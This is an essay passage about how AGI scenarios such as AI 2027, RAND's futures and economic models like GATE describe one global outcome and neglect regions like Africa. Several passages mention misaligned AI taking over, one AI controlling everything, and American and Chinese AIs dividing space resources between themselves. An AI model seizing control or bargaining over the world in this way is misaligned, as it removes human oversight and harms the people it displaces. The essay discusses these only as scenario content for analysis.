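The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, ran a worldbuilding contest in 2022. Entrants had to describe a hopeful 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years. The rules required that America, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, and that India, Africa and South America were rising quickly. These rules covered more of the world than most scenarios do, but they excluded futures in which poor regions such as Africa fall behind.

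| Scenarios | Outcome stated for | Do regions differ? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's aftermaths | Humanity | In a few, by people's own choice | None |
| *AI 2027*, first ending | Humanity | No, nearly everyone dies | One AI controls everything |
| *AI 2027*, second ending | Humanity, under American leadership | Briefly, in 2028 | Basic income and foreign aid |
| AI Futures Project's plan | Humanity, after a US–China deal | In voting power | Slower, open research lets others catch up |
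| RAND's eight futures | States | Yes, mainly in power | The study is about geopolitics |
| Worldbuilding contest | The world in 2045 | Yes, but poor regions are rising | None, the rules require it |

Five famous examples aren't a random sample, and there are exceptions. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, follows Europe separately, probably partly because it is a European organisation. In one of its scenarios, American AI companies run short of training data, Europe sees a chance to catch up, and the top AI company in one member state almost matches the American and Chinese leaders within the year.

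### Why writers might do this

Scenario writers seldom explain why they chose to write about the whole world, so the reasons have to be inferred from the scenarios.

Bostrom's singleton argument is the obvious candidate explanation, because a country's location matters less if one decision-maker controls everything. It fits both endings of *AI 2027* and several of the possibilities Forethought lists for what follows AGI, such as a takeover by misaligned AI or a globally coordinated response. But it doesn't fit RAND's futures, in which rival states survive, and it can't explain why writers who expect a world government assume it will treat every region alike.

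The idea of existential risk may also explain why scenario writers usually depict one outcome for the whole world. In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether people can recover from them. He classed both a recession in one country and a genocide as local harms, and counted a harm as existential only if it was both global and terminal. By this definition, permanent poverty in Africa wouldn't be an existential catastrophe unless it also ruined humanity's prospects as a whole. People who came to AI through concern about existential risk therefore had little reason to describe how outcomes might differ between regions.

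Forethought makes this priority explicit by comparing three AGI projects: one run by a single person, one that represents 100 million people in democratic countries, and one that represents all eight billion people. Going from the first to the second increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from the second to the third adds only one or two. So for anyone who wants many moral views to shape the long-term future, avoiding a dictator matters far more than including every country. On the same scale, leaving out all 1.5 billion Africans would reduce the number represented by less than a tenth of an order of magnitude.

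That scale may be reasonable for counting moral views, but it would be a terrible way to count people who lack medicine, and Forethought doesn't use it for that.

Scenario grids also encourage writers to depict one outcome for the whole world. A writer picks two or three uncertain things, such as whether AI is aligned and how many projects control it, and gives each one a single value for the world. Letting the values vary by region multiplies the combinations. If each of five regions could adopt AI early or late, and have a good or a bad government, there would be 1,024. But a writer doesn't have to cover them all, and could choose four or five that differ in interesting ways.

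For *AI 2027* and the plan that followed it, I suspect that the plot matters most.

Both scenarios are about a race between two countries, and other places appear only when they affect it. In *AI 2027*, Russia tries to steal the American model and fails, and the secrets its spies obtain are of little use because it has no serious AI project of its own. Mali plays no part in the story. Following Mali month by month would also have been a lot of work. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on its plan, which has over a dozen supplements but no storyline for Africa.

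The intended readers are also mostly in Washington, where policymakers worry a lot about China but very little about countries such as Mali. Rodriguez and Cox report that Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, and Alexander writes that the team moved its ideas about dividing up galaxies out of the main text for fear of putting off American policymakers.

### Models with one economy

Economic models can leave out regions more completely than stories do, because a model with one economy cannot represent a second. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates "the global economy", in which investment in AI leads to automation and automation pays for more investment. It has one representative household. A benevolent planner chooses how much the world consumes and how much it spends on chips, research and other capital, to maximize the value of that household's consumption over time.

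Epoch explains that it used a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work. This explains why the model leaves out companies, but not why it leaves out countries. The introduction lists the model's main limitations, including the quality of training data and the variety of human tasks, but geography isn't among them.

Epoch calls GATE an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics. Modellers in that field faced the same choice. William Nordhaus's DICE model treated the world as one economy, and in 1996 he and Zili Yang published RICE, which divides it into regions.

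This created a problem that a single household avoids. Economists often assume that a person's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. If the average Briton earns 25 times as much as the average Malian, an extra dollar then does 25 times as much good in Mali, so a planner who cared equally about everyone would move income from Britain to Mali until average incomes were equal. Real governments don't do this. Modellers who want realistic results therefore often give people in rich regions just enough extra weight to remove the planner's reason to redistribute. In this example, each Briton would count 25 times as much as each Malian. A modeller who added regions to GATE would have to do something similar or drop the planner.

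Measuring growth for the world as a whole can also hide differences between countries. Davidson's earlier report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, examines whether gross world product, the sum of every country's output, could grow by more than 30% a year. The United States and China together produce about 45% of world output, based on figures in his later post. If they grew by 67% in a year and every other country stood still, gross world product would pass Davidson's 30% threshold, but more than three-quarters of the world's people would live in economies that hadn't grown.

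Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, has a model that shows how easily alternative worlds could be neighbours. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them. Growth is 3.8 percentage points a year faster in Agent World on average, and by 2045 its economy is three to four times as large. (A steady lead of 3.8 points would only make it about twice as large after 20 years. The average is higher because a few simulations end with an Agent World that is larger by several orders of magnitude.)

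He presents the two worlds as alternative futures for one economy. But if America allowed AI agents while Europe allowed only tools, the same figures would be a first estimate of the gap between them. They would probably overstate it, since Europe could buy cheap American goods and copy American inventions.

Economists can include regions when their question requires it. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, ask which countries will dominate the world economy as populations age. In their transformative case, capital's share of income rises ten times as fast as it has recently. The United States then produces 25.3% of world output in 2100, close to its present share, and China 16.9%. Capital flows to wherever technology is best, and the three economists assume that America keeps a technological edge over China all century.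 The forecast is only as reliable as that assumption, but readers can at least see the result for each country.

### Futures with separate regions

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson put most of the new economy in a few very dense cities populated by "ems". An em is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, which its owner can copy and run faster than the original. Ems do nearly all the work, and the economy doubles every month or so. Most humans live outside these cities on income from whatever they own.

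Ems crowd together partly because distance is a bigger obstacle for them than for people. A typical em thinks about 1,000 times as fast as a person. A message from New York to Bamako and back travels about 14,000 kilometres, which takes about 0.07 seconds by optical fibre but would feel like 70 seconds to the em. If the other em were ten kilometres away, the delay would feel like a tenth of a second. Shipping physical goods is an even bigger problem, because the economy doubles while a machine spends a month on a ship.

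Nobody has emulated a human brain, and AI systems that work for days without talking to anyone might run just as well in a remote desert. Hanson's cities are still a useful example of deriving regional differences from a few stated assumptions. Ownership is also decisive in his scenario, since a Malian with no shares in an em city would receive none of its income except through taxes or charity.

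Climate researchers have gone much further with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five accounts of how societies might develop this century, which they use to study emissions and the damage from warming. The third, "Regional Rivalry", describes a world of nationalism, weak trade and poor schooling, where the population of poor countries grows quickly. In the fourth, "Inequality", a well-educated, internationally connected minority runs high-tech industries while most other people do badly paid work with little technology. If that technology were AI, the fourth pathway would be close to what many pessimists expect.

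The researchers chose these five storylines using only two variables: how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a warmer climate. They then projected population, education and GDP for each country up to 2100 under each storyline. So a small set of scenarios can still include regional detail. Climate researchers had a strong reason to include it, because a flood does more harm where people can't afford a sea wall.

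Scenarios that model regions separately can still produce unrealistic forecasts for poor ones. In 2003 Ian Castles, a former head of Australia's statistics office, and the economist David Henderson criticised an earlier set of climate scenarios for comparing countries at market exchange rates. Prices are lower in poor countries, so market rates make their people look poorer than they are. Suppose a rich country looks 40 times as rich as a poor one at market rates but is only 20 times as rich after allowing for prices. To cut the ratio to two within a century, the poor country must outgrow the rich one by 3 percentage points a year at market rates, but by only 2.3 after allowing for prices. A scenario that starts with the exaggerated gap and then closes it will therefore forecast too much growth for the poor country.

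Defenders of the scenarios replied that correcting this would hardly change projected emissions, because poor countries would also improve their energy efficiency more slowly. That reply is fair for climate projections, but it doesn't help anyone using the scenarios to predict incomes.

In the OECD's GDP projections for the newer pathways, poor countries' productivity moves towards the frontier at a speed that depends on the pathway. Halvard Buhaug and Jonas Vestby made a similar complaint about these projections in 2019, arguing that they were too optimistic for poor countries, particularly fragile ones, partly because they left out war and political collapse. Their case looks stronger now that Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian think the convergence of the early 2000s has reversed.

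AI scenarios could easily repeat the mistake, and the worldbuilding contest already has, by writing convergence into its rules. But Buhaug and Vestby could make their criticism only because the pathways contain figures for each country, and a statement that poverty has ended is much harder to dispute.

Regions aren't always the right units to compare, either. In Fortress World, a scenario that Paul Raskin and his colleagues in the Global Scenario Group developed in the 1990s, rich minorities respond to a worldwide crisis by retreating into protected enclaves and controlling the poor majority outside by force. The enclaves are in poor countries as well as rich ones. The economic zones in *AI 2027* could turn out the same way. If Mali hosted a zone full of robot factories, its GDP would soar and a map of national incomes would show it catching up, even if people outside the zone were no better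 off.

### When one outcome is enough

If AI kills everyone, regional differences such as the income gap between Britain and Mali no longer matter. A takeover that leaves humans everywhere without power would also end regional differences in human power, though not necessarily other differences.

Writers who think such outcomes are likely can reasonably spend most of their pages on them. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan for 2040 puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at only 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. Someone who believes these numbers should care more about whether the plan works than about which countries benefit first.

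Depicting a single outcome is also defensible for the very long run if late countries eventually catch up, as in Latham-Proença's fade. A historian in 2500 might treat AI's arrival in one country in 2030 and another in 2060 as one event, much as we talk about the invention of farming without asking which valley had it first.

This defence fails if somebody hands out something permanent before the late countries catch up. The epilogue to the 2040 plan is an example. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a LessWrong post, people receive claims to resources in space and can sell them for assets on Earth, so those who were rich before AGI end up owning far more galaxies. The post accepts that even the poorest would be rich by today's standards, but objects that someone with a thousandth of the resources might live a thousandth as long. It compares the arrangement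 to Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply.

Both the epilogue and its critic discuss this as inequality between people, but it would soon become inequality between regions. If everyone on Earth received an equal claim to space, sub-Saharan Africa would start with about 15% of it, because it has about 15% of the world's people. It would get only 2% if countries divided space according to income. But a farmer who needs money for a hospital bill has a much stronger reason to sell a galaxy than a pensioner in Seattle, so the region might lose most of its share within a few years. The post suggests banning such sales, or leaving most of space unallocated so that later generations can compete for it. Either policy would help regions that are late as well as poor people.

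### The years before the ending

A scenario that describes only the final outcome leaves out most of the lives affected by delays in reaching it. Mali has roughly 950,000 births a year, and about 90 of every 1,000 children there die before they are five, compared with six or seven in the United States. If AI-designed medicine and cheap robot-built clinics could bring the rate down to the American level but arrived 20 years late, about 1.6 million more children would die than if they had arrived on time, even though the world could be equally healthy and prosperous by 2080 in both cases. This estimate assumes that nothing else reduces the rate in the meantime, which is too pessimistic.

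Scenario writers discuss divergence when it threatens the leading countries. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander warns that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would become nine times larger relative to China's within a decade, and America could easily crush China. Under the plan, both countries would prevent this by restricting AI-driven growth to zones that each can monitor. If America's economy instead doubled every year while another country's grew by 20%, America's would become 165 times larger relative to the other country's over a decade. The plan doesn't treat that as a danger, presumably because such a country would be in no position to start an arms race.

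Rodriguez and Cox report that nations in the scenario also cap growth at one doubling a year, using tradable permits for computing power. A cap would stop the leaders from pulling away even faster. But if the same cap applied to every country, then once all of them had reached it, late countries could not grow faster than the leaders, and the gap would stop changing. Poor countries could perhaps sell permits they didn't need, if they were allocated any.

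The missing years are also when people settle who will own and govern what. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs make their real deal in July 2028, five months after people in Africa and South America notice that their regions no longer matter. The American AI gets most of the resources in space, for colonies of Americans and their allies, and the Chinese AI gets the rest. Poor countries escape poverty the following year, after everything has been divided.
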